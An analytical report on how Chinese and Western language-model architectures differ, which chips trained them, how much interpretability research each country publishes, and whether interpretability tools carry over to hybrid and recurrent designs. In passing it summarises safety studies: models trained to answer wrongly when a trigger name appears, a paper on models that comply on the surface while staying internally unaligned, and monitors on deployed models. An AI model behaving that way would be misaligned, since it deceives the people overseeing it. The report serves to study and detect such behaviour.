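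The entries that cover the whole text now take 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens need less than a gigabyte. DeepSeek's first model would need about 390 gigabytes for the same number of tokens.

### Four residual streams instead of one

V4 also changes the residual stream. It keeps four streams side by side and connects them to each layer through learned mixing weights, an arrangement known as *hyper-connections*. If $X_\ell$ stacks the four streams as rows, the update is

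$$X_{\ell+1}=B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\,F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell),$$

where $F_\ell$ is the layer's own computation. $A_\ell$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $C_\ell$ sets how much of the output goes to each stream, and $B_\ell$ moves information between streams.

Suppose two streams hold 4 and 0. If $A$ takes half of each, the layer's input is 2. $B$ moves a quarter of each stream's content to the other, which leaves 3 and 1. If the layer outputs 1, and $C$ sends all of that to the first stream and half to the second, the new streams hold 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

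DeepSeek found that the original hyper-connections often made training unstable in models with many layers. If each layer's mixing enlarged the signal by only 10%, 61 layers would enlarge it more than 300 times. To prevent this, DeepSeek allows no negative numbers in $B$ and makes every row and column add up to one. Mixing can then shift information between streams but cannot amplify it. In the example, the streams add up to 4 before and after $B$ acts.

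The model computes new mixing weights for every token, so a layer's output no longer stays in one place until a later layer cancels it. This makes interpretability tools designed for a single stream harder to use.

### Linear attention and hybrid models

The fixed-size memory in a linear-attention layer is a table of numbers, $S$. The layer stores each token's value under the token's key and reads the table with a query. In Gated DeltaNet, the version that Alibaba's recent Qwen models use, the update is

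$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top},\qquad r_t=S_t q_t.$$

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the layer writes. The part in brackets is the difference between the new value and the value the table currently returns for that key. Suppose a story says that a door is open and later that it is closed. If the layer only added new values to the table, it would return a mixture of the two for "door", but this update can replace the old value with the new one. The work per token stays the same however long the text gets.

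A fixed-size table can hold only so much before its contents interfere with each other. Raschka notes that Gated DeltaNet retrieves specific content less precisely than full attention, which is why Qwen keeps full attention in one of every four layers.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, of which 48 use Gated DeltaNet and 16 use standard attention. Only the standard layers use memory that grows with the length of the text, so that memory is a quarter of what it would be if all 64 layers used the same standard attention. If each standard layer stored 4 kilobytes per token, a text of 100,000 tokens would take 6.4 gigabytes instead of 25.6. The Gated DeltaNet layers add a fixed amount of memory, so the saving is proportionally smaller for short texts.

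According to Raschka, Ling 2.5, which uses linear attention, processes 3.5 times as many tokens per second as Kimi K2 at a text length of 32,000 tokens. Kimi K2 is an older model of the same size without linear attention.

Local attention can save about as much memory without linear layers. Some versions of Gemma 4 have five local layers for every standard one, so only a sixth of their layers keep the whole text. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, uses a similar mix in MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 60 local layers and 10 standard ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss alternates between local and standard layers.

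Tan and colleagues find that hybrids have spread quickly. None of the six releases they could classify from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 36% of releases from 2024 and 2025 and 63% of those from 2026. However, their definition includes models that only mix different ranges or forms of ordinary attention. Only six of the nine hybrids from 2024 and 2025, and nine of the 17 from 2026, use linear attention or Mamba. Nvidia built three of the earlier six, MiniMax two and Alibaba one. All nine from 2026 are Chinese, but the inventory contains very few non-Chinese releases from that year, so this is weak evidence of a national preference.

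Models from outside China and the United States don't divide into Chinese and Western designs either. AI21 in Israel adopted the Mamba hybrid early, and Falcon-H1 from the United Arab Emirates runs Mamba and attention heads in parallel within each layer. Sarvam's larger model instead stores keys and values in the compact form that DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

Companies also change architectures between models. MiniMax used linear attention in two models in 2025, went back to standard attention for M2, then moved to sparse attention for M3.

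### SpikingBrain

SpikingBrain is a good test of whether brain-inspired research in China has led to a different kind of language model. Xu Bo and Li Guoqi led the work at the Institute of Automation, and their September 2025 technical report describes versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters.

The team built both versions of SpikingBrain from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, keeping the trained weights but changing how attention uses them. In the smaller version, layers alternate between linear and local attention, so no layer keeps the full text. For the larger version, the team also copied the feed-forward networks to make a mixture of experts and kept standard attention in some layers. It then continued training on about 150 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 18 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, so most of SpikingBrain's knowledge comes from Qwen.

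A biological neuron builds up input over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. SpikingBrain condenses this into one calculation that turns each activation $x_i$ into a whole number of spikes:

$$V=\frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{mean}(|x|),\qquad n_i=\mathrm{round}(x_i/V)$$

The threshold $V$ adapts to the average size of the activations, and $k$ controls how fine the spike counts are. With $k=1$ and activations of 0.1, −0.9, 1.9 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.8 and the spike counts are 0, −1, 2 and 0. A chip built for spikes could send the 2 as two pulses and the −1 as one negative pulse, and do no computation for the zeros. The team reports that about 69% of the possible pulses do not occur.

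On ordinary processors, the software handles the counts as whole numbers and sends no pulses, so the calculation resembles *quantization*, the rounding of a model's numbers that many developers use to save memory. The energy savings remain an estimate until someone runs the model on suitable hardware.

The smaller version loses some ability in the conversion. It scores about 66% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with about 74% for the Qwen model it started from. The larger version performs closer to Qwen but has far more parameters. But the team estimates that for a prompt of four million tokens, the smaller model would begin its answer more than 100 times sooner than Qwen. Training ran stably for weeks on hundreds of C550 chips from MetaX, a Shanghai company. Training the smaller model used a modest but workable 23.4% of the chips' theoretical speed.

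SpikingBrain is therefore a new architecture within the language-model paradigm. It predicts the next token, learns from text through backpropagation and has no body. Its speed on long texts comes mostly from linear and local attention, which other developers have adopted without reference to the brain. Its distinguishing feature is spiking, which may save energy but does not give the model a new way of learning or reasoning.

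Li has since worked on hybrids that don't depend on spikes. *Modern Transformers Are Implicit Hybrids* (2026), which he co-wrote, proposes choosing each layer's mix of standard attention heads and Gated DeltaNet heads based on how much exact retrieval the layer needs. Any developer of language models could use this approach.

### Which models Chinese chips have trained

The clearest case of a very large model trained on Chinese chips is LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan. According to the official model page, *LongCat-2.0*, the full training run used "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI, and covered more than 35 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts the total at about 10²⁵ operations. The estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro is nearly the same.

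The page names neither the chip maker nor its country. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* attributes a figure of more than 50,000 domestic accelerators to Meituan. But xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, traces that number to Chinese media and says Meituan itself mentioned only domestic chips. The chips are usually identified as Huawei's Ascend 910C, but this is inferred from technical clues such as the amount of memory per chip. It is fairly safe to call the chips Chinese, but Huawei's role is unconfirmed.

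Reports conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (December 2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Nvidia Blackwell chips that smugglers had allegedly taken from foreign data centres and shipped to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (February 2026) cited a senior Trump administration official who said DeepSeek had used Blackwells. The official expected DeepSeek to claim publicly that it had used Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. When V4 came out in April, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips.

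DeepSeek reports testing part of V4's software on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The tests confirm that this software works on both but don't show which chips trained V4.

Later reporting makes a training run entirely on Huawei chips unlikely. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he wanted to train on more domestic chips and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter at the earliest. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (November 2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report about DeepSeek's plan for its next model. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the plan as a possible step from running models on Huawei chips to training them fully on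 those chips.

That description of the plan would be odd if V4 had already been trained on Huawei chips. It was more likely trained on Nvidia chips, but the direct evidence that they were Blackwells comes from anonymous sources and from a government with an interest in the accusation.

There is much less doubt that Chinese chips can run DeepSeek's models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend. Ascend chips can also train existing V4 models further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes updating all the parameters of V4 models on a Huawei cluster, partly with documents about operations research.

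Other developers report training on domestic hardware. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) covers a series of agent models developed on Chinese chips and software, and *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon.

Chinese chips can therefore train large models, but it isn't clear that they have trained one of China's best. LongCat-2.0 is not among the eleven leading models that Tan and colleagues compared. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of work on real software, Meituan reports a score of 59.5 for LongCat-2.0 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

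### What pushes designs apart and together

Chips influence model design. LongCat's sparse attention chooses some of its tokens in continuous blocks, because the hardware reads neighbouring data much faster than scattered data. DeepSeek's V4 report includes advice for chip makers, such as how much network bandwidth a chip needs to keep up with its computing speed. It also suggests replacing a common step in the feed-forward networks with one that avoids exponentials and divisions.

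DeepSeek may soon have more direct influence on chip design. Hess (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* that the company is working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. If the two companies adapted their products to each other for several generations, DeepSeek's models might run poorly on Nvidia hardware. For now, developers have good reasons to support both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Meituan, for instance, provides instructions for running LongCat-2.0 on GPUs and on NPUs, the type of AI processor Huawei makes.

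Cost affects Chinese and Western developers more evenly. Export controls make chips scarcer in China, but developers everywhere pay for memory and computation, and agents that read long files have raised those costs. This gives Google reason to use local attention, Nvidia to use Mamba, and DeepSeek to use compression. Their solutions differ, but a developer can usually copy a better one from elsewhere.

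Open publication makes architectures easy to copy. Raschka describes Moonshot's Kimi K2 as a scaled-up version of DeepSeek V3, and the French company Mistral adopted the V3 architecture for Mistral 3 Large. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. Arcee, an American start-up, combined a DeepSeek-like mixture of experts with local attention like Gemma's and a gate like the one in Qwen3-Next.

Chinese developers also use ideas from the West. Alibaba's Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet layers, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed. DeepSeek credits OpenAI with two techniques in V4, one that lets an attention head ignore the whole text and one that prevents extreme values during training. V4.1-Flash is split into two halves, an approach that builds on YOCO, a design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

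Some developers reuse trained weights as well as designs. SpikingBrain and Jet-Nemotron, an experimental model from Nvidia, have new architectures but started from Qwen's weights, which gave them most of their knowledge. According to Tan and colleagues, Nvidia's researchers first trained a less compute-intensive kind of layer to imitate the original attention, then searched for the places where standard attention was still worth keeping.

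*Distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs, works without access to the other model's weights. The US government accuses Chinese companies of using it to copy American models and, according to Tom's Hardware, has instructed embassy staff by diplomatic cable to raise its concerns with other governments. DeepSeek's V4 report also describes distillation, but from the company's own specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, so that part of the training is not evidence of copying.

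Distillation transfers behaviour but not architecture, so a hybrid model can learn to answer like a transformer. Two models with very different designs may therefore share behaviours and faults because one was distilled from the other, and comparing their architectures would not reveal this.

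## What publication records show about interpretability research

Open-weight releases show that Chinese and Western developers borrow each other's model designs freely. Publication records can help show whether they also share methods for inspecting those models. If Chinese researchers did little interpretability work, China would have few people able to examine a foreign model's internals or judge the evidence another country offers about its own models.

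An informal comparison suggests a gap in Chinese interpretability research. A commenter on a newsletter article about Chinese views of AI safety used the Map of Science, an online tool from CSET that groups research papers into clusters by which papers cite each other. The commenter searched for clusters with many safety papers and found 19. Eight had a Chinese share above 10%. The other eleven, including the one on mechanistic interpretability, had a lower share or none.

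This is weak evidence. The search doesn't show whether the Chinese share of the interpretability cluster was 1% or 9%, and the 10% threshold is close to China's share of AI safety papers overall. A cluster on *explainability*, an older field that tries to give people reasons for a model's decisions, was among the eight with more Chinese authors. Whether China looks present in interpretability or nearly absent therefore depends on which cluster is counted as interpretability. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET project that runs the map, also cautions in its *Documentation* that the data leave out papers available only in China-based journals.

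### Safety papers by country

Better figures exist for AI safety as a whole than for interpretability. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, which a machine-learning model selected using a very broad definition of safety. About 30% had an author at an American organisation, 18% at a European one and 12% at a Chinese one. Among the most-cited tenth, the shares were 44% American, 17% European and 18% Chinese.

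In a typical thousand safety articles, 120 would have a Chinese-affiliated author, and 18 of those (15%) would be among the 100 most cited. American articles are more numerous but reach the top 100 at about the same rate (44 of 300), while European articles do so less often (17 of 180). ETO counted only articles with English titles and abstracts, so the Chinese rate could be inflated if Chinese researchers tend to write up their stronger work in English.

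The American share comes to about 13,500 articles and the Chinese share to about 5,400. To close this gap, there would have to be about 8,100 missing Chinese-language articles, or three for every two Chinese articles that ETO found. That seems a lot for a field whose main conferences publish in English, but nobody has counted the missing articles.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, tracks more recent Chinese work on frontier safety, which concerns risks from the most capable models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. It rated interpretability work as more limited than work in other directions. Early in 2025, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* listed mechanistic interpretability among the subjects of new Chinese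 papers. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia's count reached about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

No Western count uses the same method. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred interpretability papers a month. China's output is about equal to the low end of that range, and the high end is several times larger.

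### Interpretability in the world's conference papers

Conference proceedings give a worldwide baseline but no breakdown by country. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to measure how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black communities. One language model screened titles and abstracts, and a second coded the candidates in detail. They identified 2,182 safety papers, 761 of them mainly about interpretability.

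Interpretability papers, counted together with a few on monitoring, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 (19 of 34) to 32.5% in 2025 (about 417 of 1,282). Their number grew more than twentyfold, but research on attacking and constraining language models grew even faster.

Even the fall in share is uncertain. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an online analysis of three of the same conferences through mid-2026, classifies 657 of 2,328 safety papers as interpretability. But in its data, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. Both studies used DeepSeek models to classify papers by title and abstract. The most likely reason they disagree is that they defined safety differently, since Silva puts the robustness of narrow vision models in a separate class. There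 are so few papers from 2020 that reclassifying four of them would change interpretability's share that year by about 12 percentage points.

Silva counts 580 safety papers worldwide in 2024 and more than twice as many in 2025. Concordia's rising totals for China could therefore mean that Chinese researchers are producing a larger share of safety papers, or only that their output is growing along with the field. Neither conference study reports authors' countries, so there is still no good figure for China's share of interpretability papers in 2025 or 2026.

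### What Chinese groups work on

Chinese interpretability research grew partly out of explainable AI, and some of that work began in the United States. In 2018 Zhang Quanshi, Wu Yingnian and Zhu Songchun, then all at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained an image classifier so that each filter in its upper layers would respond to a single part of an object, such as a cat's head. A person could then see which parts had led to a decision. Zhang later built a research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Zhu founded BIGAI.

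Their approach makes a model easier to understand by changing how it learns, whereas mechanistic interpretability more often examines a finished model to work out what it has learned. Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft did this in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022). They gave a language model several differently worded sentences about one fact, such as the capital of Ireland, and calculated how much each neuron in the feed-forward networks contributed to the right answer. Neurons that scored highly across many of the sentences were candidates for storing the fact. They then suppressed or amplified those neurons to see whether the answer became less or more likely. Because this intervenes on the model's internals, it would meet the strict definition of mechanistic interpretability used by Barez and colleagues.

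A group at Fudan University in Shanghai works on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into features. Its *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is a public set of 256 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a similar collection for its own Gemma 2 models, a few months earlier. A researcher who knows how to use one collection could learn to use the other fairly quickly.

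Researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory have applied interpretability to safety more directly. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua compared a model's neurons before and after safety training, then transplanted activations from the safer version to test which neurons mattered for safety. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), with authors at the Shanghai laboratory, used probes on copies of one model saved during pre-training to find out when the model began to represent distinctions such as toxic versus harmless text.

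The podcast's notes cite two Chinese papers from March 2026 with similar aims. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* is motivated by the concern that a model may comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned. *SafeSeek* is an attempt at a general method for identifying the circuits behind a model's safety behaviour. The host of The Cognitive Revolution presents these and other Chinese safety papers as close counterparts of Western work. Because the host selected them to make that case, they show that such counterparts exist but not how common they are.

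Universities do most of this research in China. The host found no equivalent of the American non-profit sector, where a wealthy donor can support a small group working on an unpopular idea for years. An unusual line of research may therefore have fewer places to start there. But speakers at the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua in July 2026, which the host attended, said they hoped to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, and credited research by several Western safety organisations.

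### Changing priorities in the West

Anthropic has followed Google DeepMind in moving away from trying to explain models completely. On 3 December 2026, its interpretability team said in Lindsey's priorities update that it would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms in full and was having more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools on deployed models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

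This brings Anthropic's stated aims closer to those of the Tsinghua and *SafeSeek* papers, which start from a safety problem and look inside the model for its cause. But Anthropic's team can study the company's strongest models and test a monitor on real traffic, while a university group is usually limited to open-weight models.

Publication lists will be slow to reflect the change. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page of an online review that sorts papers by research agenda, lists 44 papers under sparse coding, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. It lists 12 under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to training examples, and only three under "pragmatic interpretability", the label for lightweight tools aimed at concrete safety problems. Probing, one of these tools, was common long before anyone called it pragmatic, so the last count may be low more because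 the label is new than because the work is rare.

Most Western safety research also happens outside the famous companies. In the three-conference analysis, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind 42. DeepMind staff had some role in 107 papers, OpenAI staff in 74 and Anthropic staff in 51, while 120 papers credited the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. These figures cover all safety topics. The tracked organisations and funders had a part in only 150 of the 954 papers examined from 2026, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* does not report how many of the other 804 came from China.

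### Work that the counts miss or misplace

Companies don't publish all their research, and some of what they publish never goes to a conference. Anthropic puts many interpretability results on its own website, including its work on natural language autoencoders, so conference totals understate its output. Counts can also contain mistakes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which found that 39% of leading companies' public safety papers were about improving human feedback, had to be corrected because faulty code had left out relevant papers.

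Publication records may be a worse guide to research at Chinese companies than elsewhere. In 2026 China Economic Review reported, in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, that the research firm SemiAnalysis had looked for published safety results for 857 models from nine Chinese developers. It could match results to a specific model in 31 cases, and in only nine were the results available by the time of release. The companies may have run other tests privately. The count covers safety tests, not interpretability papers, but it suggests that when a Chinese company publishes nothing on a subject, that is weak evidence that nobody there works on it.

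Publication databases can miss work that has been presented publicly. At an event alongside Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, the podcast's host saw a presentation on confining hazardous capabilities to particular experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so that an operator could switch them off. It resembled a method the American company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The host could find no paper about the Chinese project, so a count of papers would include only the American version.

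Labels cause a different kind of error. An earlier classification had put 344 papers under explainability. Silva's method assigned 19% of them to safety and 45% to reliability, and divided the rest between ethics and general machine learning. If Chinese groups more often describe their work as explainability, for which the Map of Science offers weak evidence, a strict definition of safety would exclude more of their papers. Interpretability work can also be missed within the safety category. About 820 of Silva's safety papers analyse model internals, and at least 59 of these must have a main label other than interpretability. A paper on safety neurons could easily be one of them.

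National totals are usually based on authors' addresses, which show where people worked but not where they came from or went next. Suppose three authors in Beijing and one in Boston write a paper. If every country with an author gets full credit, China and the United States each gain one paper. If credit is divided equally among the authors, China gets three-quarters of a paper and the United States one-quarter. ETO uses the first method, so its national shares can overlap.

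Migration can make these totals a misleading guide to expertise. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* counts as American research, but two of its three authors later led groups in China. Dai Damai, first author of the knowledge neurons paper, later joined DeepSeek and was first author of the report that introduced its mixture-of-experts design. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations connects the network. Many of them had switched between universities and companies. A database that assigns each person to one country would hide some of the links through which methods spread.

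### The claim that the technologies are "incompatible"

In March 2026, news reports described national differences much more starkly. One was ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge*, about the United States, China and Europe. It was based on *The AI Triad* (Lin, Hua and Ying, 2026), a seven-page article in the first issue of *Artificial Intelligence & Environment* by researchers at South China Normal University.

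Researchers compared policy documents with benchmark scores for 13 models, data on chip supply chains, patents, and publication records for nearly 500,000 papers. These sources cover each region's goals, output and model performance. On a combined scale out of 100, GPT-4 scored 95, Claude 3 scored 94, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 90 and Mistral Large 2, from France, scored 89. Benchmark scores don't show whether two models have similar designs, so they provide no evidence about compatibility. The number of papers also doesn't show whether a method from one country works on a model from another.

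The study describes incompatibility as a possible future, though the headlines presented it as current. Its corresponding author said that national policies were reinforcing separate paths that "could become increasingly incompatible over time". The study outlines three scenarios for the next five years. In the first, the paths become incompatible. In the second, the regions compete but agree on limited technical standards. In the third, a serious accident or political crisis forces them to coordinate.

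The word has some basis for chips and law. Export controls split the supply of hardware, and a company that operates in all three regions has to satisfy three sets of rules. According to a news summary, *The AI Triad* also says that architectural choices differ between the regions in ways that make their systems harder to use together. Released models offer little support for that claim. Mistral built its next large model on DeepSeek's architecture, Fudan trained its sparse autoencoders on a Meta model, and a tool from an Anthropic fellowship runs on an Alibaba model.

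## Experiments on whether interpretability tools carry over between architectures

Fudan's sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama show that an interpretability method can carry over from one country to another. But Llama is a standard transformer, the kind of model researchers designed most of these tools for, so this work doesn't show that the method can carry over to a new architecture. Many of China's leading open-weight models and several American ones now use other designs. If the tools failed on those designs, an inspector could have every parameter of a model and still learn little about how it works.

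### What each tool reads

An interpretability tool depends on a model's architecture because it reads a particular part of the model. Some tools also change the model's activations. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to push the model toward some behaviour. In *activation patching*, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes.

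| Tool | What it reads or changes | Designs that affect it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, steering vectors | Residual stream | Parallel residual streams | Tests on recurrent models; inference for parallel streams |
| Sparse autoencoders | Usually the residual stream | Parallel residual streams | Tests on small recurrent models; inference for parallel streams |
| Attention maps | Attention weights | Linear and compressed attention | Follows from the mathematics for linear attention; inference for compressed |
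| Activation patching | Any activation | Mixtures of experts, fixed-size memories | Tests on hybrids |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Output text | Reasoning in hidden states | Tests on small looped models |

A linear attention layer moves information between tokens differently from standard attention, but it still adds its result to the residual stream, so a probe or a sparse autoencoder gets the same kind of input.

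DeepSeek V4's four parallel streams are a bigger change. A sparse autoencoder could take in all four streams, which would make its input four times as wide, or only the mixture that each layer receives. Either way, because the mixing weights change from token to token, a feature of the same strength could affect the next layer strongly at one token and hardly at all at another. This is an inference from the design, and testing how much it matters would require training autoencoders on V4. V4's compressed attention should also make attention maps less precise, since a heavily compressed layer can only show which block of 128 tokens it used.

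Mixtures of experts complicate patching. As Barez and colleagues explain, a patch in one layer can change which experts the router picks in later layers. A change in the output may then come from the patched information or from the new choice of experts. To separate these effects, researchers could run each patch a second time with the original experts fixed, but that would double the work. There are also many more routes to search, since V4-Pro's router has about four trillion ways to choose its six experts in a typical layer.

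### Why a linear layer has no ordinary attention map

For a text of two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), values 3 and 5, and a query of (0, 1), standard attention gives the tokens weights of 0.36 and 0.64 and returns 4.28. The weights are positive and add up to one, so it makes sense to say that a little over a third of the layer's output came from the first token.

Plain linear attention multiplies each value by its key and adds the results into one memory, which here is 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4). Reading this memory with the query (0, 1) returns 4. The layer never computes a weight for each token, but a researcher can work out what the weights would have been by taking the dot product of each key with the query. This gives 0 and 0.8, and the weighted sum of the values, 0 × 3 + 0.8 × 5, is also 4.

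The delta rule, which Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers use, corrects the memory instead of only adding to it. With full update strength and no fading, the memory after the first token is (3, 0). For the second token's key, this memory would return 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The right value is 5, so the layer adds only the missing 3.2, and the memory becomes (3, 0) + 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.92, 2.56). The query now returns 2.56.

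The implicit weight of token $j$ at position $t$ is

$$w_{tj}=\beta_j\,k_j^{\top}\Big[\prod_{i=j+1}^{t}\alpha_i\,(I-\beta_i k_i k_i^{\top})\Big]\,q_t,$$

where $\alpha$ controls fading and $\beta$ the update strength. The second token's weight is still 0.8. The first token's is 0 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48, and −0.48 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 gives 2.56.

These weights add up to 0.32, and the first is −0.48, so raising the first value from 3 to 4 lowers the output to 2.08. The −0.48 doesn't measure how well the first token matches the query, because that token's key has no overlap with the query. The weight comes entirely from the correction the layer made when the second token arrived, and would be 0 without that token. In standard attention, a new token shrinks all the earlier weights by the same proportion, so it can't turn one negative. In a delta-rule layer, a token's weight can depend on every later key,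 and a long document may have tens of thousands of them.

A researcher can still calculate exactly how much each token contributed. But it would be a mistake to draw the weights as a heat map and assume the bright spots show which tokens the model relied on. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can often mislead even in ordinary transformers.

Some measures built on attention weights can be adapted to linear layers. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) did this for attention entropy, which describes how widely a head spreads its attention. In small models they trained themselves, the linear layers showed patterns similar to those of standard attention with built-in position information. The Fudan team used this finding to design a linear layer with a limited window. A model with this layer, trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens, found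 a planted item in texts of 64,000 tokens every time.

### Early tests on recurrent models

Mamba and RWKV are *recurrent* models, with a fixed-size memory and no standard attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied several transformer interpretability tools to these models, and most worked with little change.

One experiment used models trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes were trained only on prompts with "Alice", which the models answered correctly. On the Bob prompts, the probes could still recover the right answer from Mamba's activations, much as they could in a comparable transformer. Steering also worked on Mamba, though somewhat less strongly. The largest shift was about 15 percentage points, on questions about wanting to survive, compared with about 20 for the transformer,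 on questions about making things up.

The fixed-size memory also gave researchers a new way to change a model's output. Paulo and colleagues added a vector for "use French" to RWKV's memory just before its reply, and the model wrote a story in French about dogs.

The features inside the two kinds of model are similar as well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer of about the same size. For each Pythia feature, the Fudan researchers looked for the Mamba feature whose activity matched it best over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison with two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, and got 0.76. Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model reached 0.81. Changing the architecture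 therefore lowered the correlation by only about 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did.

Comparing individual neurons instead of features showed almost no similarity between the models, so the choice of tool mattered more than the choice of model. The study also found an induction circuit in Mamba, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The circuit had much the same structure as in a transformer, except that Mamba often stored information about a token one position late, so a researcher who looked at the usual position could have missed it.

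Both models had fewer than 200 million parameters and were trained on the same data. The best matches were mostly simple features, such as single words or punctuation marks, while features for more complex ideas matched less well. A feature for deception would probably be one of the complex ones. But complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so architecture isn't the main reason. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) compared similar small models over ten million tokens and also found no systematic divergence.

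### Hybrid models

Hybrids are now a more relevant test, because Alibaba, Moonshot, Nvidia and IBM all release them. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the linear layers in hybrids do more than store background, so the few standard attention layers don't account for everything of interest.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid models a short dictionary in the prompt, with eight entries such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. They studied Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0, which use different kinds of linear layer. When they ran only the earlier layers of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, it could not find the answer until they included one particular standard attention layer. In the full model, that layer put 83% of its attention on the right entry, so a researcher with only an attention map might have looked no further.

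The three linear layers just before the attention layer determined what it looked up. Suppose two prompts contain the same dictionary, but one asks about "banana" and the other about "ginger". When the researchers copied the output of those three layers from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt, the model gave banana's value in 99% of cases. Copying only the layers' memory worked equally often.

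Deleting the three layers would not have revealed this on its own. Accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers found the answer another way, even though the original layer's attention on the right entry fell to 6%. An inspector who tests a component only by removing it could therefore wrongly conclude that it does nothing. The smallest Granite model had no such backup, and deleting the corresponding layers reduced its accuracy to zero.

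Zeng and colleagues then moved layers between models, using simple linear maps to translate between their activations. They replaced the two blocks of linear layers that did this job in the 7-billion-parameter Granite model with Qwen's single block. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero with no replacement and 14% with a plain linear function, so part of a Chinese model could do the work of its American counterpart despite a different design and separate training. The reverse swap was much less successful, raising accuracy only from 35% to 46%, compared with 75% for the original Qwen model, which they had cut short to keep the backup layers from helping.

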